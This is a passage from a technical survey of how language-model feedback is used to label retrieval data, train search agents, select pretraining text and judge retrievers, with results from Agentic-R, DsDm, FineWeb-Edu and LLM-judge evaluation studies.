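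A stronger judge tends to help because stated judgement depends mostly on reading comprehension. Whether a passage supports an answer depends little on who will read it, and a stronger model judges this more accurately. It also writes better drafts, which matters most for questions that require several facts. Judges tend to select supporting passages even when they already know the facts, so a weaker reading model still gets the passages it needs.

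When utility is measured by whether a passage helps a model answer, a stronger model can be a worse source of feedback. It can answer more questions without passages, so there are fewer questions for which any passage helps. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 80.4% with passages useful to Qwen3-14B but 77.7% with passages useful to Qwen3-32B. A developer should therefore get stated judgements from the strongest affordable model, but measure utility with the target model or, failing that, with one that can answer no more questions unaided.

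Using a better judge still leaves scores well below the upper bound. On Natural Questions, where the upper bound is 74.6%, Qwen3-8B scored 58.4% with all 20 passages, 58.6% with its own selection from them, and between 57.4% and 58.0% with selections from the other three models.

### A search agent

The usefulness of a passage is harder to judge when a model searches several times. *Agentic-R*, from January 2026, gives the example of a question about who founded the honky tonk (a country-music bar) at the centre of John Travolta's third major acting role. The agent first searched for the role. E5, a general-purpose retriever, returned a biography of Travolta. The agent wrongly guessed from it that the film was *Get Shorty* and ended up with the wrong founder. The Agentic-R retriever returned a passage about *Urban Cowboy*, which is set around Gilley's Club, and one more search found the founder,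 Mickey Gilley.

The biography was relevant to the first query but sent the agent in the wrong direction. The method therefore uses both a judge's relevance score and the agent's final answer. Training works as follows:

1. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B answers questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, searching up to five times for each. The current retriever finds 20 candidate passages for every query the agent writes.

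2. A stronger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reads all 20 candidates together and gives each a score from 0 to 100 for how well it answers the query. No dataset has reference answers for these intermediate queries, so the judge first tries to infer one from the agent's full search history and the correct final answer. If it isn't sure, it scores the passages without one.

3. The agent returns to the point where it wrote the query, reads a single candidate, and continues until it reaches a final answer. It repeats this for all 20 candidates. A candidate gets a 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly, and a 0 otherwise.

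4. The candidates that led to a correct answer rank first, and the judge's score decides the order among them. The top candidate becomes the positive if it led to a correct answer and scored at least 60. If no candidate meets both conditions, the query drops out of the training data. The negatives come from the lower-ranked candidates.

5. The retriever trains on these examples with a contrastive loss like InfoNCE, taking both the original question and the current query as input. The agent then trains with the improved retriever and writes new queries, which provide new training examples for the retriever.

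Step 4 can turn good passages into negatives. Suppose two passages each identify *Urban Cowboy* and lead to the correct answer, Mickey Gilley, but the judge scores them 92 and 90. Only the first becomes the positive, and training may push the second down. Excluding passages from the negatives if they led to a correct answer and scored at least 60 would avoid this without extra computation.

The final answer is also a noisy signal of a passage's usefulness, because the agent may be able to answer without the passage, or a later search may make up for a useless one. Step 3 doesn't include a run without a passage, so it can't detect either case. If all 20 candidates lead to a correct answer, the choice of positive depends only on the judge's score.

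*Agentic-R* reports the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven sets of questions. The comparison includes a version of REPLUG trained on the same two datasets, and two search agents that played no part in training:

| Search agent | E5 | REPLUG | Agentic-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with Agentic-R | 41.7% | 41.8% | 45.0% |
| R1-Searcher | 41.7% | 40.8% | 43.6% |
| SimpleDeepSearcher | 37.2% | 37.7% | 39.4% |

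Agentic-R beat the next best retriever by 3.2 points with its own agent and by about 2 points with the others, so much of the benefit carries over to agents that didn't supply the feedback. With its own agent, Agentic-R also needed about 10% fewer searches than REPLUG on HotpotQA and 15% fewer on TriviaQA.

Some of the conclusions drawn from small differences depend on very few questions. One of the seven sets, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions but counts as much in the average as sets with thousands. After one round of training, the average was 42.3%. It fell to 41.1% without the final-answer signal and to 40.6% without the relevance score, which *Agentic-R* takes as evidence that relevance matters more. Without Bamboogle, the two losses are almost equal, at 1.2 and 1.3 points. With R1-Searcher, training the retriever for a second round raised the average by 1.2 points, but by only 0.3 without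 Bamboogle. A third round brought no improvement even with Bamboogle.

We can learn from an agent by observing which documents it opens, which takes less computation than rerunning it for every candidate document. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the search agent Tongyi-DeepResearch on 10,000 questions with four different retrievers and kept the 20,893 runs that ended in a correct answer. They counted a document as a positive for a search if the agent opened it before its next search and a judge concluded from the agent's subsequent reasoning that it had helped.

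Chen and colleagues treated useful documents that the agent had already read as negatives for later searches, because reading them again adds little. Ordinary retrievers often return such documents. In an earlier collection of runs, 55% of the documents the agent opened came up again in a later search. The researchers found that these negatives contributed more to the results than the other kinds they tried.

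ITER also gave the retriever the agent's earlier queries, which helped. In *Agentic-R*, adding earlier queries lowered R1-Searcher's average from 42.5% to 39.7%. The training labels may explain the difference. ITER's labels depend on what the agent has already read, so the earlier queries help the retriever predict them. Agentic-R doesn't label documents as negatives for repetition, so earlier queries may mostly distract its retriever from the current one. *Navigation-Informed Embeddings* (2026) also trains a retriever on an agent's path through documents, using their order as a graded relevance signal.

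### Sharing out credit among searches

Model feedback can also train the agent itself. This affects the retriever too, because a retrained agent writes different queries. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent tries the same question several times and learns from the runs that did better than average. If $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a run's advantage is

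$$A=\frac{R-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that question. Training makes the steps of a run with a positive advantage more likely and those of a run with a negative advantage less likely. But every search in a run gets the same advantage, including searches that found nothing.

Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use a judge to divide the credit for a correct answer. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, decides whether each search found new, relevant evidence and whether the agent's reasoning at that point was correct. Only searches that pass both tests get credit. If $c_t$ is the share given to search $t$ and the run has $n$ searches, the new advantage is

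$$A_t=A\,c_t\,n,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n}c_t=1$$

Suppose a correct run has an advantage of 1 and four searches, and the judge approves two of them. Those two get an advantage of 2 each and the others get 0, so the average is still 1. In a failed run, every search gets the same penalty. The judge therefore can't make a failed run count as a success, which limits the damage its mistakes can do.

The judge agreed with human experts on 95% of 97 searches. That figure may be optimistic, because Wang, Xi and colleagues refined the judge's instructions during the same calibration. On 400 difficult questions, the method raised the accuracy of an agent based on Qwen3-8B from 29.9% to 31.4%, or by about six questions. With only one of the judge's two tests, accuracy was between 28.6% and 29.2%, lower than with no judge. Differences this small could be chance, but they suggest that a poor judge can reduce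 accuracy.

*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a more limited task. It uses artificially generated questions, each with a list of the facts needed to answer it. The judge finds the first search that turned up each fact. That search earns a reward in addition to the credit for the final answer, so a search can be rewarded even in a failed run. With a 30-billion-parameter agent, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 49.1% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, but only from 10.3% to 11.1% on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions.

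Checking for a list of required facts leaves less room for the judge's opinion, but the list may not match what the agent needs. In a sample of training questions, the typical correct run found only 42% of the listed facts, compared with 26% for the typical incorrect run. This suggests that agents reach many correct answers without most of the listed facts, or that the judge misses some of the facts they find.

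It isn't clear that crediting each search separately is worth the trouble. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared rewarding only the final answer with three methods that credit individual steps, none of which uses a judge. Rewarding only the final answer gave the highest average accuracy in three of five settings.

Their results also show the risk of using a weak target model as its own source of feedback. One method, IGPO, rewards searches that raise the agent's own probability of the correct answer. With Qwen3-8B, IGPO scored 49.1%, close to the simple reward's 49.5%. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, it scored 29.7%, compared with 45.5% for the simple reward. Zhao and colleagues think the weaker model's probabilities were mostly noise.

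Final answers can mislead too. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual 2018 Wikipedia collection lacked evidence needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The agent trained with the simple reward still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, apparently often by guessing from memory. Training on a more complete collection raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, which was more than the differences between the methods. *Agentic-R* used the same Wikipedia collection and one of the same question sets, so its minimum relevance score is an important safeguard. Without it, a useless passage could be labelled a positive example because the agent guessed correctly.

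### Replacing the source or target model

Developers often replace language models, and the signal determines which labels the change affects. If a developer replaces only the target model, stated judgements usually remain valid because they depend little on which model reads the passages. The developer can keep the same retriever unless the new target model has trouble with the passages it retrieves.

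Measured utility depends more on the target. If the new model knows more, some old positives will no longer have positive utility, but they still contain useful evidence and are unlikely to harm training. Switching to a smaller, cheaper model is more of a problem because it may need help with questions the old model could answer unaided, and those questions have no positives. The developer can find these questions by having the new model answer every question once without passages, then test the candidates only for the questions it gets wrong. For a model like Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this takes about 9 runs per question instead of 21.

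If a developer replaces the judge partway through labelling, the new judge may accept more passages per query than the old one. The old and new labels may then conflict, as human and model-made labels can. Before continuing, the developer should have both judges label the same few hundred queries. If the results differ much, the best option is to relabel everything, which is usually affordable with stated judgements. The next best is to keep each judge's labels in a separate training stage.

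Changing a search agent's model also changes its queries. The results for ITER are somewhat reassuring. Chen and colleagues tested it with six agent models from three families, and each one gave more correct answers with ITER than with LRAT, an earlier retriever trained on agent searches. But both retrievers learned from Tongyi-DeepResearch, so the comparison doesn't show how much better each agent would do with a retriever trained on its own searches. To check whether retraining is worthwhile, a developer can collect a small set of searches from the new agent, train a copy of the retriever on them, and compare the agent's final answers when it uses each version.

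## Choosing documents to train a language model on

A document in a model's training text changes the model's parameters, so it can affect every later answer, even on other subjects, while a retrieved document affects one answer. Developers choose training text from web crawls containing billions of pages. As with retrieval, they can ask people which documents are useful, ask a language model, or measure how the documents affect the model.

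### Measuring a selection by training on it

A direct way to compare selections of documents is to train one model on each, keep everything else the same, and compare the models' scores. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called DCLM for such tests. It provides 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and fixes the training recipe for each model size. Its CORE score averages accuracy over 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

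Training the smallest model (412 million parameters) once takes about 26 hours on an H100, a processor for AI work. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter model takes 240 hours, and the longest run with a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes 7,300. Each run gives a score only for the whole selection of documents. To test a single document this way, a developer would have to train with and without it, and chance differences between the two runs would almost certainly hide its effect.

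Developers therefore experiment with small models and hope the results hold for large ones. When Li and colleagues compared ten selection methods, scores from 1.4-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with those from 6.9-billion-parameter models.

### Asking people what a model should read

Li and colleagues tested whether people can recognise useful training text by asking 16 AI graduate students and professors to rate 499 web documents. The documents were a random sample from the pool after duplicates and obvious junk had been removed. Each document got three ratings of good or bad for "usefulness for LLM training", and the raters could look up the tasks the models would be tested on. The raters first saw sample ratings, in which a recipe for five-spice noodles was rated good and a contact page for a telephone prayer line was rated bad.

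Pairs of raters agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three raters agreed on 281 documents. If the raters accepted documents at similar rates, kappa was at most 0.42, so even experts agreed only moderately on which documents a model should be trained on.

Li and colleagues then found that filters that agreed better with these ratings didn't always produce better models. They measured agreement by ROC-AUC, the probability that a filter scores a random good document above a random bad one. Chance is 50%. AskLLM, a filter that asks a language model whether a document would be helpful for training, reached about 82%, but the model trained on its selection had a CORE score of only about 28.5. Several filters based on fastText, a simple word-based classifier, produced models scoring above 31. The fastText filters that produced the best and worst models both had an ROC-AUC of about 73%.

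Human judgement still has some value despite this result. In a separate comparison, AskLLM's selection scored 28.6, against 27.5 without any such filter. ROC-AUC measures agreement across the whole ranking, but the filters kept only about the top 15%, so a filter can agree with people overall and still choose badly among the documents it keeps. The instructions also asked raters to look out for personal information and vulgar language, and avoiding those doesn't raise a model's CORE score.

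Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose text that isn't diverse enough. Nobody tested this by training a model on human choices, because 499 documents are far too few.

The best fastText filter used a different kind of human judgement. Its examples of good text were instructions with answers and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0 when trained on text selected with this filter, and 35.7 when the filter's examples of good text came from Wikipedia instead.

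### Estimating each document's effect

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, skip the question of what good text looks like and estimate what each piece of text does to a trained model. Let $L(S)$ be a model's loss on some target tasks after training on a set of documents $S$. The best selection of a given size has the lowest loss, but nobody can train a model on every possible set. DsDm instead gives each document $i$ a fixed weight $\theta_i$ and adds up the weights:

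$$L(S)\approx\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

The method works as follows:

1. **Choose the target tasks.** Engstrom and colleagues used SQuAD (questions about a passage), Jeopardy (trivia questions) and LAMBADA (completing a passage).

2. **Divide up the candidate text.** They used C4, a web crawl that had already been through basic cleaning, and cut it into about 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens.

3. **Estimate the weights.** In principle, this means training many small models on random subsets and finding the weights that best predict their losses. Suppose there are three documents, and the loss is 2.6 after training on A and B, 2.8 with A and C, and 3.0 with B and C. The weights are then 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 1.6 for C, so A is the most useful. To avoid so many training runs, DsDm approximates the weights from gradients, which describe how training on each piece would change a model's parameters.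 It computes them on four models with 125 million parameters each.

4. **Select the text.** DsDm averages each piece's weights over the target examples and keeps the pieces with the lowest averages.

5. **Train the larger model** on the selected pieces.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on DsDm's selection averaged 38.3% over 15 tests, compared with 36.3% for one trained on random text. The first model matched a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random text with twice the compute. Two other methods selected text resembling Wikipedia, books and other well-regarded sources, and the models trained on it averaged 35.6% and 35.2%, slightly worse than with random selection.

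The gains were largest on tests that resembled the target tasks. Accuracy on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%.

Some of the selected text looks useless, and a person would probably throw it away. For SQuAD, it included an advertisement for leather sofas and a dictionary entry for "adventurer" followed by lines such as "There can be adventurer reflexes." Engstrom and colleagues note that such pieces contain questions or definitions, which may be why they help a model answer questions.

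Estimating the effects also takes a lot of compute. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, computing the gradients for all of C4 on four small models takes about three times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. At that size, doubling the training compute would add less compute than calculating the gradients. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a proportionate amount of text, the gradients would add only about 11% to the training compute, and developers can reuse them.

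### Effects that change and interact

DsDm gives each document one weight for the whole of training, but a document's effect may depend on what the model has already learned. *MATES* (2024) measures effects again as training proceeds. It takes the current model $M$, trains it for one step on document $x$ to get $M_x$, and calculates

$$I(x)=L(M)-L(M_x)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the target tasks. A positive $I(x)$ means that the document helped. This is close to measured utility in retrieval, except that the model trains on the document instead of reading it in a prompt. MATES measures only a sample of documents and trains a small model to predict the rest. Selection took 11.5% of the total compute for a 1-billion-parameter model.

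In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to 20,000 samples of program code and confirmed that effects change during training. The rank correlation between effects measured after 20 billion tokens and after 100 billion was only 0.26. Between 80 billion and 100 billion it was 0.69, so the effects became more stable later in training. The effects also depended on the task. Code that helped with standard programming exercises tended to hurt performance on a set of data-science problems.

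A document's value also depends on which others are chosen. Two near-copies may each help on their own, but the second adds little after the first, as with duplicate passages in retrieval. In *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that when documents are chosen by their individual effects, the selection begins to differ from the best group after about a hundred documents, fewer than a model typically reads in one training step. Their method, Group-MATES, measures the effects of pairs of documents and learns to score a document lower if it resembles one already selected.

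### Filters trained on a model's ratings

A cheaper approach is to ask a language model to rate documents. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training set, was built this way. Llama-3-70B rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, with instructions to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. Rating all 15 trillion tokens of the FineWeb collection with Llama would have cost too much, so a small classifier was trained to predict its ratings. Running the classifier still took 6,000 H100 hours. FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages the classifier scored at 3 or higher, which contain 1.3 trillion tokens.

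The ratings are Llama's stated judgements, and the classifier's F1 score of 82% shows only that it predicts them well. Training provides direct evidence of usefulness. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. These gains show that the selection as a whole helped on school-like tests, but not that Llama rated any particular page correctly.

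Yu, Peng and colleagues compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with methods based on measured effects. All the methods selected from text that DCLM's fastText filter had already cleaned, which makes further improvement difficult. The scores below are on the CORE scale, and the middle columns cover two of its five task categories.

| Selection method | Reading comprehension, 1.4B model | World knowledge, 1.4B model | All 22 tasks, 1.4B model | All 22 tasks, 412M model |
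|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1 | 30.8 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 14.7 | 33.6 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| MATES | 22.5 | 30.4 | 30.3 | 22.3 |
| Group-MATES | 22.5 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 23.5 |

Selecting documents with the FineWeb-Edu classifier improved factual knowledge but made reading comprehension much worse. Overall, it was no better than random selection for the larger model. The methods based on measured effects did better overall, but Group-MATES's advantage over random selection shrank from 2.1 points to 1.2 with the larger model.

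Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the educational value of each of their code samples from 1 to 5, then compared the ratings with each sample's measured effect on the model. As the rating rose from 1 to 4, the average effect tended to fall, although for Java exercises it rose. About 90% of the samples got a 1 or a 2, so the averages for higher ratings are less certain. Still, GPT-4o's ratings were a poor guide to which code would help this model.

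Even when people and models agree about the quality of a text collection, their ratings may have little to do with the result a developer needs. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) reports that four judge models and six human experts ranked four versions of a collection in the same order of quality, but the better-rated versions did not lead to more accurate retrieval. The experiment did not test pretraining.

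### What happens with larger models

The best filter for a small model may not be the best for a large one. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested multilingual versions of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. The FineWeb-Edu version was best for models with 1 billion parameters, and the DCLM version was best on average at 3 and 8 billion.

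Effect-based methods have been tested on a smaller scale. *BLISS* (2025) used a 160-million-parameter model to help select training text for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, which was up to 1.4% more accurate than when MATES selected the text. But Xing and colleagues found that small models poorly predicted effects on their 1-billion-parameter model, so estimates from small models may not hold for larger ones.

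With enough compute, filtering may do more harm than good. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl. Small models did better with most of the filtered sets than with the raw text. But models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after many passes through it. A 330-million-parameter model even improved when the researchers added web pages with all their words in random order. Such pages still show which words occur together, and a large enough model can apparently learn from that without getting worse at handling normal sentences.

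The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so it did worse partly because the model had so little text to learn from. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the full 240-trillion-token pool, training on everything would beat a moderately strict filter only at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. For now, most developers have more text than they can train on, so they still need to choose. But a document that hurts a small model may help a larger one, so its usefulness depends on the model, as it does in retrieval.

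### What benchmark scores leave out

Measured effects are direct evidence of usefulness only for the tasks measured. If those tasks are school-style tests, the selection will favour text that helps with them. FineWeb-Edu has proportionally more pages on education and history than FineWeb, and fewer on travel, entertainment, and business and law. A page about what to do after missing a cruise ship may therefore be less likely to be kept, even though a traveller would value it more than a page about the history of shipping.

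The filter also affects which kinds of text a model predicts well. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better than models trained on unfiltered FineWeb at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, but worse at predicting general web text, Reddit discussions and tweets in African American English. They were also worse at predicting posts from 4chan and Gab, a loss many developers would welcome. A developer can't use a benchmark of school questions to determine which of these losses matter.

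Some filtering depends more on style than on content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text to sound like Wikipedia can raise its educational score enough to pass the filter. First-hand advice in casual language may fail the filter because of its style.

Filters can also raise benchmark scores by keeping text that resembles the benchmarks. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a set of high-quality documents from ordinary web text. Stricter filtering usually improved the answers that models trained on the filtered text gave to school science questions, but often made those models worse at predicting the high-quality documents. The classifiers selected documents that were unlike ordinary web text, and these happened to be closer to the benchmarks.

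In the extreme case, a filter keeps the test questions themselves. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment that mixed 35 benchmark items into 99,965 web documents. DCLM's classifier ranked the items so highly that keeping the top 5% of documents would make a leaked item about 20 times as common in the training text. Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they found with two benchmarks, and their model's scores didn't fall, so leaks probably don't explain DCLM's results on those two. A developer who compares filters should still run this check for every benchmark.

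Developers can choose targets that reflect what people value. DsDm works with any target that has a measurable loss, so the targets could include good answers to travellers' questions, or conversations in the dialects that users speak. People would then decide what the model should be good at, which they can judge better than which web pages to train it on. The targets need to be varied, because Engstrom and colleagues found that models trained on text selected for LAMBADA alone did worse on factual questions than models trained on randomly selected text.

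## Testing a retriever trained on model feedback

Which of two retrievers scores higher can depend on whether people or a model labelled the test. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that on MS MARCO's human labels, their retriever trained on human labels beat the one trained on Qwen's selections, with a mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10) of 38.6 against 35.3. They also had a different model, GPT-4o-mini, label results for 200 MS MARCO queries. On those labels, the retriever trained on Qwen's selections scored higher, with 87.5 against 83.7.

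### Why the winner changed

For the second test, Zhang, Tang and colleagues collected the top 20 results from four retrievers. GPT-4o-mini picked the useful passages using the prompt Qwen had used to label the training data, but with the reference answer in place of a draft. It picked far more passages than MS MARCO's editors had, probably about a dozen per query, judging by the retrievers' other scores. With so many correct choices, a good retriever usually ranks one first, so both scores are high. The 3.8-point lead is equivalent to moving a useful passage from second place to first for about 15 of the 200 queries.

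The reversal alone can't show which retriever is better, because each test may favour the retriever trained on labels similar to the test's. The human labels leave out many good passages. GPT-4o-mini may share preferences with Qwen, and the two models had nearly the same instructions. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained the second retriever further on all the human labels, its score rose to 39.3 on the human labels and fell to 84.7 on GPT-4o-mini's.

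Other results from the same study help to decide between the two explanations:

| Test | Trained on human labels | Trained on Qwen's selections |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, human labels (MRR@10) | 38.6 | 35.3 |
| MS MARCO, GPT-4o-mini's labels (MRR@10) | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| TREC 2019, human labels (NDCG@10) | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| TREC 2020, human labels (NDCG@10) | 71.6 | 71.0 |
| Llama's answers on MS MARCO (ROUGE-L) | 35.7 | 34.7 |
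| Llama's answers on Natural Questions (exact match) | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| Qwen's answers on Natural Questions (exact match) | 43.6 | 44.9 |

The two retrievers score almost the same on TREC's labels, which are more complete than MS MARCO's. The TREC tests have only 43 and 54 queries, but they can still show that a retriever is poor. The one trained with REPLUG scored only 58.7 on the 2020 test. Most of the difference between the two retrievers on MS MARCO's labels therefore probably comes from passages that its editors never marked.

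On MS MARCO, a retriever that finds the marked passages has an advantage in the answer scores, even if another passage would support an equally good answer. This is because ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording follows the reference answer, which an editor wrote from those passages. On Natural Questions, the retriever trained on Qwen's selections leads by about as much when Llama writes the answers as when Qwen does, so its lead doesn't depend on the same model choosing the training labels and writing the answers.

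### Circular evaluation

GPT-4o-mini's labels are open to a more general objection. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because both try to predict which documents are relevant. If retrievers are scored against a model's labels, one that copies the model gets a perfect score, and a better one loses points for every mistake of the model's that it corrects.

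Suppose a judge model accepts the port-agents passage and a packing list for the cruise query, but wrongly rejects the passage about who pays. A retriever that returns the two accepted documents scores 100%. If it returned the who-pays passage instead of the packing list, it would score 50%, although a traveller would prefer those results.

Soboroff and two colleagues saw a related effect in 2001, when they treated randomly chosen documents from the retrievers' pooled results as relevant. The best retrievers then looked as bad as the worst. Other researchers later explained that random choice favoured documents that many retrievers found, whereas the best retrievers stand out by finding documents that others miss. Scoring systems against labels that come from a retrieval system measures how similar they are to that system.

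Human labels have the same ceiling, as Soboroff acknowledges. A second assessor scored against the first would also get less than 100%. But a search engine for people is supposed to find what people need. Matching a person's choice is therefore at least some evidence of success, while matching a model's choice is evidence only if the model predicts people's choices well.

Soboroff also argues that anyone who trusted a judge model would use it as the retriever. This argument is less convincing for now, because a strong judge can't read 8.8 million passages for every query. A developer can still use the judge to compare retrievers that are all worse than it but need much less compute. Soboroff makes an exception for judges with information that the retrievers lack, such as human labels for the test queries. The test by Zhang, Tang and colleagues partly fits this exception, because GPT-4o-mini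 had the reference answers.

Clarke and Dietz (2024, revised January 2026), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined this danger using the TREC 2024 retrieval runs, which both people and the judge UMBRELA had graded. One team had built a run, uwc1, to exploit the judge. The team pooled the top results of 15 rankings, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had GPT-4o compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human labels.

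Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. The reordering consistently improved the systems' scores on human labels, so UMBRELA is a good ranker, but its labels were no longer a good measure of the reordered results. Twelve systems had an NDCG above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels, while the same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on human labels. Kendall's tau between the system rankings from UMBRELA's labels and from human labels fell from 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the two rankings ordered only three of the ten pairs of systems the same way.

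The fall in tau probably overstates the damage. Reordering every system's results with the same labels makes the systems more alike, and people graded only 27 queries, so the human ranking of near-equal systems is uncertain. The inflated scores are stronger evidence of damage. The problem is milder for a retriever trained on a judge's labels, because it hasn't seen the labels for the test queries. But it can still learn the judge's labeling patterns from the training queries, which would inflate its score in the same way.

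### Judges favour similar rankers

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, looked for this inflation in rankers that hadn't learned from the judge at all. They took the top 100 passages from a keyword search for each TREC query and reordered them in several ways. Some orders came from language models. Others came from the human labels, either used exactly or with deliberate mistakes, such as swapping the two best passages with the two worst. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded the passages using UMBRELA's prompt. These are some of the NDCG@10 scores for 2019:

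| Source of the ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| FLAN-UL2, comparing pairs | 0.734 | 0.928 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Human labels, two best and two worst swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 |

The ranking with swapped passages is almost as good as RankT5's when judged by the human labels, but far worse when judged by Gemini's. Gemini also scored every language-model ranking in the table higher than the ranking that follows the human labels exactly.

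Human labels can also favour a ranking made from human labels, because the assessors' mistakes it repeats are counted as correct. Some of Gemini's preference for the language-model rankings may therefore be right. But Gemini also seemed to favour its own model family. It scored the Gemini 1.5 Flash ranking significantly higher than FLAN-UL2's in both years. On people's labels, the two rankings didn't differ significantly, and FLAN-UL2's scored slightly higher in 2020. Rewriting the passages with Gemini didn't raise their grades, so source bias probably isn't the cause.

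In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight rerankers from three families as judges. Each one rated its own ranking highest, then those of others in its family, then the rest. A reranker's preference for its own ranking is almost guaranteed, since it uses the same scores to rank and to judge, but its preference for its family isn't. A reranker could agree well with people and still show this bias. On the 2020 queries, Rank1-7B had a kappa of 0.45 with the assessors, the same as UMBRELA.

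Another Qwen model is therefore a poor judge of a retriever trained on Qwen's labels. GPT-4o-mini is a better one, but its instructions should differ from those given to the model that labelled the training data.

### Rankings of the best systems

The usual defence of model judges is that they rank retrievers much as people do. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite UMBRELA's tau of 0.89 on the 2024 runs as an example.

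But a high tau is easier to reach when some of the systems are bad. Among the top 20 systems in 2024, Clarke and Dietz found a tau of only 0.51, so UMBRELA and people disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs of systems. Tau also depends on the mix of systems. When Balog and colleagues compared only the six rankings based on human labels for 2019, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a tau of 0.60 with people. When they included the keyword and language-model rankings, tau fell to 0.08, which means Gemini and people agreed on 49 of 91 pairs.

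A developer who has retrained a retriever has a harder comparison to make, because it involves only a few systems, they are usually similar in quality, and one of them was trained on model feedback. A high tau over dozens of varied TREC runs is weak evidence that a judge can tell which of these systems is better.

A judge can also make chance differences look real. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, looked at pairs of runs with no significant difference on human labels. GPT-4's labels showed a significant difference in NDCG for 54% to 94% of these pairs, depending on the year. GPT-4 had labelled many more queries than people had, which makes small differences easier to detect, but with equal numbers of queries the share was still 36% to 67%.

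These figures reflect more than the judge's errors, because people and GPT-4 labelled different queries. Two groups of people labelling different queries would also disagree about some pairs. Otero and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust a small "significant" gain on a judge's labels, but not to assume that half of such gains are false.

### Which retrieval scores predict good answers

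A developer whose retriever serves a reading model can avoid the dispute about labels by scoring the model's answers, but must then run the whole system to test each change. A retrieval score that predicts answer quality would save time and show which passages led to poor answers.

Salemi and Zamani compared four ways of labelling 50 retrieved passages per question, including their own single-passage method, eRAG. The table shows Kendall's tau between each question's retrieval score and the quality of the answer the model wrote from all 50 passages. Each figure is the best from six ways of turning the labels into a score.

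| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (KILT provenance) | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Judge model (Mistral 7B) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Passage contains the reference answer | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | – |
| Single-passage answers (eRAG) | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Salemi and Zamani conclude that the model reading the documents is the best judge of the retriever. The table supports this only for a system like theirs, where the reading model, T5-small, has just 60 million parameters. The results were similar with 220 million, which is still tiny. Mistral 7B is also a weak judge by current standards.

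The human labels were at a disadvantage as well. KILT's labels mark whole Wikipedia pages, and Salemi and Zamani counted every 100-word passage from a marked page as relevant. If only one of a page's 40 passages has the answer, the other 39 are still counted as relevant. Labels for individual passages would probably have predicted the answers better.

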